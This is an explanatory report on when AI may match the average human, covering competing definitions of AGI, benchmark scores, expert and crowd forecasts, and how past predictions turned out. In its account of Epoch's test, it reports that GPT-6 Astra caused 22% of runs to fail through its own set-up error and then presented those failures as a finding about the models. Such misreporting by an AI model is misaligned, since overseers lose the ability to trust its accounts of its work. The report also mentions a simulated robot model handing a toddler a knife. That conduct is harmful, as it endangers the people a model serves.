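# When AI Will Match the Average Human, and How an Economic Downturn Could Move the Date

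## What is being forecast, and how close AI is to it

Human-level artificial intelligence usually means a computer system that matches people across the whole range of mental work, whereas earlier programs matched them only at single skills such as chess. Researchers, companies and professional forecasters publish estimates, called timelines, of when such a system will arrive. Many now give dates in the 2020s or 2030s. Some forecasters add a caveat about the economy, because training and running AI takes a great deal of money and a severe enough downturn could cut off funding.

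A typical forecast is that AI will reach human level in the 2020s or 2030s unless the economy collapses. It contains a threshold, a date and a condition, and the threshold causes most of the confusion. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about AI research can still give dates decades apart, because one means AI that matches an ordinary adult and the other means AI that matches the best specialist in every profession. Some forecasters don't define the threshold. The investor Nathan Benaich ended the predictions in the *State of AI Report 2026* with "AGI 2027". AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a broad label for AI with general human abilities. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asked how anyone could grade that prediction a year later, given that the report never defines the term.

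### The thresholds, from lowest to highest

The lowest commonly used bar for AGI comes from Shane Legg, a co-founder of what is now Google DeepMind. Legg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that an AGI is a machine able to do "the sorts of cognitive things that people can typically do, possibly more", which Legg also calls "minimal AGI". This definition does not require physical skills. Average-human AI, meaning AI that can do the mental tasks a typical adult can do, is the same idea. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a study of what might follow human-level AI, sets a similar bar, the median human level on most cognitive tasks.

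"Most" tasks is an easier standard to meet than "virtually all", the wording in a written version of Legg's definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the industry's forecasts, quoted and attacked that version in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*. He objected that Legg had changed the meaning the two had discussed in public the year before.

A higher standard is the typical worker. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), drawing on *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), grades systems against skilled adults. A "competent" system performs at least as well as the 50th percentile, an "expert" one reaches the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. Because the comparison is with skilled adults, a system that translates Portuguese contracts must match the median translator to count as competent, not the median adult, who cannot do the task.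 The "employment test" of Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, is similar. As MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) recounts it, a machine of truly human level should be able to do the jobs people are employed to do.

The Forecasting Research Institute asks LEAP, its panel of experts and practiced forecasters, to forecast a harder milestone. According to Lee, AI must surpass professionals in the top 10% of their field, across 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times what those professionals cost.

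The next level above the top tenth is that of the best experts, which Legg calls "full AGI". The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes it as the entire range of human cognition, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Large surveys of AI researchers use the highest bar, which is machines that can do every task, including plumbing, better and more cheaply than human workers, with no help from people.

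The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a well-known milestone it calls the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI lab would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI. This milestone does not fit on this ladder because a system could reach it and still be unable to follow the plot of a film.

### What "average" means for a machine

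People read "average-human AI" in at least two ways. Under one, the machine must equal the median adult's score on every task, a test few people would pass. If ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would reach the median on all ten. Human abilities are correlated, so the real share is larger. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of abilities has a correlation of 0.5 (0 means no relation, 1 a perfect one), the share is one person in eleven. But this standard is easy to meet on tasks where most adults have no skill, such as proving new theorems, where the median score is roughly zero.

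"The average human" can also mean a single ordinary person, with all of that person's abilities considered together. Such a person is below the median at many things but lacks no basic ability. They still remember on Friday what a colleague explained on Monday, and they learn to use the till at a new job within a shift or two. A machine could beat the median adult at nine tasks out of ten and still lack a basic ability that nearly every adult has.

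IQ tests hide this difference because they sample a handful of abilities and combine the results into one number. This works for people because those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, so the abilities the test leaves out are probably in line with those it covers. Nobody has grounds to assume the same of a language model, which may solve the puzzles brilliantly and remember nothing new the next day. A model may also have seen the questions, or near copies of them, in its training text, in which case its score means little, as it would for any test-taker who had seen the questions beforehand.

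*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure the whole range of human cognitive abilities. It defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is somewhat above average (the test includes calculus). Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built from a century of test results. The paper divides the abilities into ten domains worth ten points each, and adapts tests that psychologists give to people.

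| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 gained 30 points over its predecessor in two years, but none of them came from long-term memory storage. That domain covers ordinary tasks, such as recalling the main conflict in a film from last weekend or applying a formatting rule the user explained earlier in the week. GPT-5 also scored zero on visual reasoning and on the part of the retrieval test that checks for made-up answers.

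Whether 57% is a fair summary of GPT-5 depends on how one combines the ten domain scores. Adding them lets strength in mathematics offset a lack of memory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that in people, an extreme deficit in any one faculty usually leads to serious impairment overall. A geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give GPT-5 a zero because it scored zero in one domain. A milder penalty for unevenness gives it roughly 24%. The whole-person reading of "average" is closer to these stricter rules than to the plain sum.

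In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the table is more than a year behind the best systems. The field has not settled on this measure either. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), including Legg, wrote in the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that there is no clear framework for measuring that progress, and they proposed one.

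### Where AI stands in late 2026

At its best, AI is now far beyond the average human and in some areas beyond experts. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had gone unproven for 167 years, along with proofs separating major classes of algebraic problems by difficulty. People still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. None of this would raise a score like the one above, because GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics.

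AI models are nearing the maximum score on some standardized tests. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that the model scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. MindStudio pointed out that the ARC-AGI-3 set-up let the model keep its reasoning from one step to the next, while the older models in OpenAI's chart had worked under less favorable conditions. ARC Prize, which runs the test, called the result a real step change in interactive reasoning but cautioned that it does not prove general intelligence. Scores on ordinary computer tasks are lower but rising. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a success rate of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer's programs, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol reached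 65.7% and needed about 75 minutes.

Realistic office work is harder for AI. The AA-Briefcase test gives models multi-week projects with thousands of scattered files, including emails, meeting transcripts and data exports. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model in June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on just 3% of the tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria. Anthropic has since replaced that model more than once.

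More recently, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, tested models on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye graded the results in October by the standard they would apply to an employee (*We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026). The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the grading sheet. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work. They also warn that 65% does not mean the models are two thirds of the way to automation, since they may have met the easier items first.

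When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the text limit for the models being tested too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too crowded to read, even though it had many examples of Epoch's style. However, Epoch had to drop basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time.

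In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested these two newer models, both out by mid-November, and four others. Again, none met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although their scores are roughly equal at the top of Epoch's own index of benchmark results. This 17-point gap is a reason to distrust benchmarks as a guide to employment. Fable 5.2's average is also a reason not to give the failures too much weight, since they may not last long.

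These results are weaker evidence about average-human AI than they first appear, because an average adult would also fail a multi-week consulting project and most of the tasks that Epoch's specialist employees do. The office tests are relevant to the higher thresholds, those of the skilled worker and the good professional. For the lowest threshold, the more useful evidence is how AI performs on things that nearly everyone can do.

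Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tests how well language models control a simulated humanoid in tasks that include household chores. The robot has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practices a task five times, then attempts it in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. Across ten tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part from a conveyor onto a cart. All the models could walk the robot to a goal. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got a total of five dishes into the rack, and no attempt at the laundry ended with any item in the washing machine.

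Chores require physical skill, which the thresholds for average-human AI leave out. Some of the trouble robots have with chores surely lies in their hands, but some of it is mental. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions. When controlling the robot, they often misread what was around them, and understanding a room is a cognitive task that people can typically do. The small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The experimenters chose situations likely to bring out failures, so this rate doesn't show how often it would happen in a real home.

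### Whether average-human AI already exists

Some say AI has already reached the level being forecast. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four scholars at the University of California, San Diego, make this case in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They cite a Turing test from March 2025, in which judges chatted by text and tried to tell the machine from the person. The judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real humans. The scholars also cite AI's gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad and its work with leading mathematicians on new proofs. They argue that no single person is good at everything, so it would be odd to deny a machine general intelligence over gaps that we forgive in one another.

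Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, replied that much of this evidence consists of benchmark results, which measure particular abilities under controlled conditions and do not establish general intelligence. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the comment treats "general intelligence" and "AGI" as the same thing. This objection seems right, and it matters for forecasts because a system can be generally intelligent, in the sense of being good at many unrelated things, without reaching any of the percentiles forecasters use to define AGI.

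Lists of what AI cannot do have a poor record as rebuttals. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd weighed both sides and noted that frontier models could not finish a Pokémon game that children finish, were weaker than experts at novel research, and could not make a sandwich. The sandwich example has held up better than the other two. By the launch of GPT-6 Astra, playing Pokémon was a stock demonstration, and November's proofs have made the claim about research hard to sustain in mathematics.

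Much of the dispute comes from the two meanings of "average". Chen and colleagues have the stronger case if AI is compared with people task by task on what adults commonly do with text, and that case has grown stronger since they wrote. They do not have the stronger case if AI is compared with the full range of an ordinary person's abilities. The last published score for retaining new information was zero, and models that excel at written tasks still misinterpret physical settings such as a kitchen. Without new scores on the same test, it is uncertain how far the newest systems have closed the memory gap. Legg, who sets the lowest bar, was still giving odds on minimal AGI as a future event. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick called Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", which is a fair description of the current state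 of AI.

### Dates, odds and downturns

A useful forecast gives probabilities by year. Suppose someone puts the chance of average-human AI at 20% by the end of 2028, 50% by the end of 2033 and 80% by the end of 2045 (the figures are invented). The median date is 2033, the year by which this forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. This does not mean the forecaster expects it to happen in 2033, since the same forecast leaves a 20% chance that it won't have happened by the end of 2045. Forecasters use the median rather than the ordinary average because an average date can't be calculated for anyone who gives some chance to "never".

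The date also depends on which event is being forecast. The capability date is when a system able to meet the threshold first exists, perhaps in one laboratory and at great expense. The deployment date is when such systems are widely used in the economy. Methods that extend a trend, such as the length of task that an AI can finish, estimate the capability date. The measure from Hendrycks and colleagues also concerns capability, and they state that it does not directly predict automation. As a small example of the gap between the two dates, Fable 5.1 can make an acceptable basic chart most of the time, but Epoch, whose whole business is to follow AI closely, has so far automated that step only in part.

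A recession is a broad fall in output and employment that lasts for months or longer. An investment bust, as used here, is a sharp fall in spending on AI after investors lose confidence in it. Either can happen without the other. Households may stop buying cars while technology companies keep building data centers, or AI funding may fall sharply while the rest of the economy is fairly healthy. "Economic collapse" suggests something worse than an ordinary recession, but forecasters who use such phrases seldom state how much worse. They are making a conditional forecast, which gives a probability assuming that no collapse happens and doesn't estimate the date if one does.

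### From money to use

A downturn can affect AI capabilities only indirectly, starting with the funding for data centers and chips. Existing models would remain as capable as before. The funding comes from investors, lenders and the profits of the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft. Data centers and chips provide compute, the processing used to train, test and run AI models. Laboratories use compute to train larger models and run more experiments, which makes AI more capable. Companies and households then pay to use the models, and this revenue helps finance the next round of investment.

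A fall in AI spending need not produce an equal fall in compute or an equal delay in the capability date. Builders may finish a data center after investors have turned pessimistic because they have already ordered the chips, and researchers may find methods that get the same ability from less compute. A slump can also shift the deployment date by changing how eager firms are to buy software or do without staff, regardless of how the models have progressed.

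## What experts, panels and forecasters say

Most published dates for human-level AI come from asking people. Researchers have asked conference audiences, people who publish academic papers, practiced forecasters and anyone willing to register on a website. Executives and critics also offer their own dates. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a list that the research project AI Impacts maintained until 2024, contains 20 surveys. The oldest is from 1972, when Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, polled 67 British and American computer scientists on when a computer would show intelligence "at adult human level". Their median answer was 50 years, or 2022.

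That was a cautious answer for 1972, and it doesn't fit the common belief that early AI researchers all expected quick success. Median estimates in later surveys range from the 2030s to the next century. Part of this range reflects real disagreement about AI, but a surprising amount comes from how the question is worded.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports one of the larger surveys that came closest to asking about average-human AI. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts when machines would "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the phrase "human-level" because it tends to put people off, but one expert still replied that they could not tell what a typical human was. The wording was unclear because a typical human can't do most professions, so respondents had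 to decide for themselves whether to picture a typical nurse or a typical adult in a nurse's job. Müller and Bostrom later thought they should have explained "most" too.

Of about 550 people invited from four groups, 170 replied. Each gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such machines, assuming no major disruption to science.

| Group | Replies | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
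|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All (medians) | 170 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on people from the AGI conferences, who supplied 42% of the replies and mostly believe in pursuing general AI directly. The other groups had medians of 2048 or 2050. The mean of the 50% dates is much later, at 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and a few people gave very late answers. Müller and Bostrom left out anyone who ticked "never". Only 4% did so for the 50% date, but 16.5% did for the 90% date, so the median 90% date of 2075 is somewhat too early as a summary of the whole group's views.

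In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues used a more exact threshold, a machine that does almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. AI Impacts lists 296 respondents, all of whom had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. They gave a 10% chance of such a machine by 2039, 50% by 2059 and 90% by 2119. (*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) gives the median as 2060.) Their 50% date was nearly 20 years later than that of the 2012–13 respondents, but for a threshold that is probably a little higher.

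Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run the largest series of surveys with colleagues. They ask researchers who publish at top AI conferences about the highest threshold, machines that outdo human workers at every task. They tell respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the answer should be a capability date. The median was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in 2022. In October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, it was 2047. In that round 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those invited, and 1,714 answered this question. They gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 90% chance only by 2186.

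In the same survey, Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 2116.

A later survey in the series, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, polled researchers in 2024 and summed up their views as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But they answered two years ago, before most of the advances in mathematics, coding and computer use described in the previous section. The 2047 estimate is older still, from the year GPT-4 was released, so it is misleading to quote it as what AI researchers think today.

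### The expert panel in 2026

The best source for a current view is LEAP, the panel whose demanding definition of AGI appears in the previous section. It includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, who earned that label by making accurate predictions in geopolitical tournaments. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports the results of the panel's eighth round of questions, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026.

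The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, and for the year this will happen if it does. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. For the year, experts gave a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a probability of 80%, with a median year of 2047.

It is tempting to report this as "experts expect AGI in 2050", but 2050 is the median only for futures in which AGI arrives this century. To get an ordinary probability, one has to multiply by the chance of being in such a future:

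- by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20
- by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40
- by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60

So the panel gives AGI roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50 / 0.80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% and 75% points, which suggests a date around 2057.

These figures are approximate because the product of two medians need not equal the median of the products. Suppose one panelist gives a 90% chance of AGI this century and, if it does arrive this century, a 30% chance that it comes by 2050. A second gives 80% and 50%, and a third gives 30% and 90%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' individual chances of AGI by 2050 are 27%, 40% and 27%, so the median is 27%. The real panel's answers are probably less lopsided, but an error of several percentage points would not be surprising.

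More importantly, the panel was forecasting something harder to achieve than average-human AI. Its AGI has to reach the top tenth of professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. A system could match an ordinary adult at everything an ordinary adult does and still fall far short of this standard, for example because it was only a mediocre tax lawyer. Most of the panel would also have to agree that the system qualified, which adds some delay. For average-human AI, the panel's dates are therefore better read as upper bounds than as estimates.

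The panel's answers about software support the same point. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks that AI can complete reliably, counted in hours of a skilled person's work. The median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed at 80% of tasks of eight hours or more. Superforecasters said 2028 and members of the public said 2037. So the experts expect AI to handle a full day's programming by 2030 but put AGI decades later. Evidently they think most of the remaining difficulty is outside programming, or in the last few percent of reliability and skill.

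### The Metaculus crowd

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and build a public record of accuracy. Its best-known question about AGI is *When will the first general AI system be devised*, posted by Barnett (2020). About 1,900 people have answered it, and the site combines their forecasts.

The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) has moved a lot. It was 2055 in January 2022, according to *Futures with Digital Minds*, then April 2030 in early 2025 and October 2033 in October 2025. In February 2026, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career advice organization 80,000 Hours, found a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In mid-2026 the Metaculus median was November 2030, with a 25% chance by late March 2028 and a 75% chance by October 2036.

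The crowd's median is therefore roughly where it was at the start of 2025, after shifting by about three years and back. The crowd has become more certain, though. The middle half of its probability covered eleven and a half years in early 2025, from October 2026 to April 2038, and about eight and a half years in mid-2026.

To meet this threshold, a system must satisfy four conditions, one of which involves robotics. 80,000 Hours argues that the robotics condition makes the test too hard in one way, since a system could do most office jobs without being able to handle physical objects. The test is too easy in another way, because it doesn't require working on a long project or having an original idea, so a system could pass and still be unable to hold down a remote job. The best models had trouble with dishwashers and laundry, so robotics may well determine when the threshold is met.

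Metaculus has an easier version of the question, about a "weakly general" AI. In mid-2026, the median forecast for it was September 2027. Earlier forecasts were too early. When The Decoder reported on the question in 2023, forecasters expected such an AI in January 2026.

### Named forecasters

Shane Legg has kept to nearly the same date for AGI for longer than almost anyone. In 2009 he published a probability curve that peaked in the mid-2020s and had an expected value close to 2028, according to Aigazine's *AGI probability forecast from 2009 points to 2028 timeline*. In 2023 he told Dwarkesh Patel that the chance of AGI by 2028 was 50%, which Losey (2023) calls very optimistic in *Shane Legg’s Vision*. More recently he gave the same odds for minimal AGI, his equivalent of average-human AI, and The Decoder reports that he expects full AGI three to six years later. On November 25, 2026, he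 raised the odds to a provisional 65%, now for minimal AGI before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

Legg's 2009 forecast of 2028 has held up remarkably well, given that many AI researchers would have thought the date absurd at the time. Marcus's complaint that Legg has changed his definition is serious, because the value of a steady date depends on a steady threshold. But the latest forecast leaves only thirteen months, so people will soon be able to check it if they can agree on what counts.

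Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, has given 2029 as the date since the 1990s. His test is a strict form of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for human in conversation.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, uses a more demanding definition of AGI than Legg does but expects it only slightly later. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis expects AGI in two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. By AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which no average human would pass because it requires making a discovery on the level of general relativity.

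The heads of the other leading labs have been at least as bullish. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (April 2025) that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, so by spring 2030. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said in January 2025 that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists Amodei at 2026–2027 and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who has no lab to promote, at 2028–2030. Sam Altman of OpenAI was by then writing about "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Such statements are hard to use as forecasts because "could by 2027" is compatible with both a 10% chance and a 90% chance, so it cannot turn out to be badly off as Legg's 65% can.

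Skeptics often dispute the method rather than give a date. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, has argued for years that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, said in 2024 that the industry's fixation on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) cites a March 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI.

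However, that result is weaker evidence about dates than it seems. The respondents judged whether present methods are enough, but labs do more than enlarge old models. A researcher could believe, without contradiction, that scaling alone will fail and that someone will find the missing idea by 2032.

### Why the dates differ

Much of the gap between forecasts comes from different thresholds, which press coverage tends to hide. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts the LEAP panel with company leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg, and it treats AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, a system that could outperform human intelligence on all fronts. Legg's minimal AGI wouldn't count as AGI by that standard. Someone could consistently accept both Legg's 65% before 2028 and the panel's 20% by 2039 if they believed AI would take a long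 time to get from the level of an ordinary adult to the top tenth of every profession. Legg doesn't believe this, so he and the panel do disagree, but by less than their dates suggest.

Wording affects forecasts even when the threshold is the same, and the surveys by Grace and colleagues contain the clearest example. An occupation is a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do every occupation too, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the median date for occupations was 2116, 69 years later than the median of 2047 for tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites this gap as evidence of how much framing matters, but it attaches Müller and Bostrom's milder definition to the 2047 date. This makes the gap look like a difference between an easy threshold and a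 hard one, when both were extreme.

The instructions told respondents to ignore jobs like the priesthood, where people may insist on a human, but perhaps some considered them anyway. 80,000 Hours suggests that respondents may not have been thinking carefully, and another pair of answers supports this. The median researcher in 2023 gave AI a 25% chance of doing all tasks by the early 2030s, but only a 5% chance of being able, by 2033, to do the job of an AI researcher, which respondents knew well. AI research is made up of tasks, so the second has to be at least as likely as the first.

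*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) handles such inconsistency by pooling the 2023 answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This is a fairer summary than 2047 alone, but not obviously a better forecast, because averaging contradictory answers does not show which one respondents would keep if someone pointed out the contradiction.

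The format of an answer can affect survey results as much as the wording of the question. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) describes an earlier survey by the same institute about human extinction by 2100. Respondents who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. When the institute asked for odds of one in some number, with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Dates for AGI are probably less sensitive to format, since people find it easier to think about years than about tiny probabilities, but a survey median is still not a precise measurement.

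The same essay criticizes LEAP's first report for a different reason. Panelists read three scenarios for AI in 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress, and estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose each one as the best match. The institute then presented these shares as probabilities, which are not the same thing. If every panelist thought slow progress 60% likely, each might still expect the whole panel to agree eventually on one scenario, whichever it was, and the average share would depend on how panelists turned that expectation into estimates. The institute revised the report, as the discussion under *Introducing LEAP* shows. The 2026 AGI question explicitly asks for a probability, but it still concerns what the panel will agree on.

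Survey results also depend on who answers. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it and to fill in surveys about it. AI Impacts adds that people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take. But the people closest to the work also know the most about it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the respondents to one open survey as junior, with fairly short timelines and a high estimate of the risk of catastrophe, so they were not a representative sample of experts.

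The size of this effect is hard to judge. It looks modest in Müller and Bostrom's survey, where enthusiasts at the AGI conferences and philosophers at a meeting with a keynote by the famous skeptic Hubert Dreyfus had median estimates only eight years apart. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed by much more on the Metaculus definition of AGI. In 2022, a group of 33 superforecasters gave it a 25% chance by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with excellent records and a strong interest in AI, gave it about 28% by 2030. Some of the 18-year gap is due to news, since ChatGPT appeared between the two forecasts. Because both groups were skilled and used the same definition, the rest must come from what they knew about AI or from their prior interest in it.

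Money is the other common explanation. A chief executive who says that AGI is three years away can more easily raise capital, hire researchers and justify the price of a data center. Such executives need not be dishonest, because people who think AGI is distant seldom found companies to build it. 80,000 Hours nevertheless argues against dismissing these leaders, since they see the next generation of models before anyone else. Hinton expects AGI at about the same time as these leaders do, even though he left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI ever since.

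### How past forecasts have turned out

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's collection of forecasts of human-level AI, which covers several decades, is the usual reference on past predictions. Müller and Bostrom, citing a later paper by Armstrong, Sotala and a colleague, write that such predictions are often inaccurate and tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, no matter when the forecaster makes them. A date that is always 25 years away contains little information about AI. Breezy Scroll's *AI researchers suggest a 5% probability of human extinction* mentions another result, from 2012 research, that experts' long-range predictions were no more accurate than those of the general public.

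The clustering is a good reason to distrust past forecasts that gave round numbers, but it does not describe current forecasts very well. The Metaculus forecast fell from 50 years away in 2020 to roughly four in mid-2026. The lab leaders have given two to five years, whereas a forecaster who merely repeated "25 years" would now say 2051.

Recent forecasts of specific AI abilities have mostly been too slow. In 2022, the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to write simple Python programs by about 2027, but it could do so by 2023 or 2024. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by about 2054. AI solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). A proof of the Riemann hypothesis,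 another Millennium problem, followed in November. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who had predicted this kind of progress. Marcus called his July 2025 prediction "pure fantasy".

LEAP's experts did somewhat better on mathematics. In 2025 a quarter of them gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30% or less. Their forecasts of test scores were worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that in the survey round of November and December 2025, the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 on a set of hard programming problems. Todd found that the best score had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. In spring 2026 the experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. On May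 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours.

Todd compared several groups' forecasts over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to eighteen. He says he underestimated progress too. He forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

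One reason not to conclude that every forecast of AGI is too late is that events that happen earlier than predicted can be scored first. If a hundred researchers predict events for the 2040s, the only predictions anyone can score in 2026 are those for events that have already happened, and all of these will have been too late. Predictions that were too early won't show up as errors for another twenty years. This weakens the evidence from the mathematics forecast in particular. It doesn't explain the errors in the LEAP forecasts for 2026, which had short deadlines and could have been wrong in either direction.

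The second reason is that forecasts about work and general intelligence have often been too early. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five well-known predictions and found one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four that failed were Hinton's claim that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site picks the most prominent predictions, so this is not a fair sample. But three of the four failures concern jobs, where change requires more than a capable model. Other forecasts about the use of AI were too low or correct. OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in annualized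 revenue by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion at the end of the year, and most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment yet.

A reasonable correction would move the surveys' capability dates earlier, though nobody can calculate by how much, and the lab leaders' dates a little later. The LEAP experts who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026 raised their estimate of AI's impact by 2040 only slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9.

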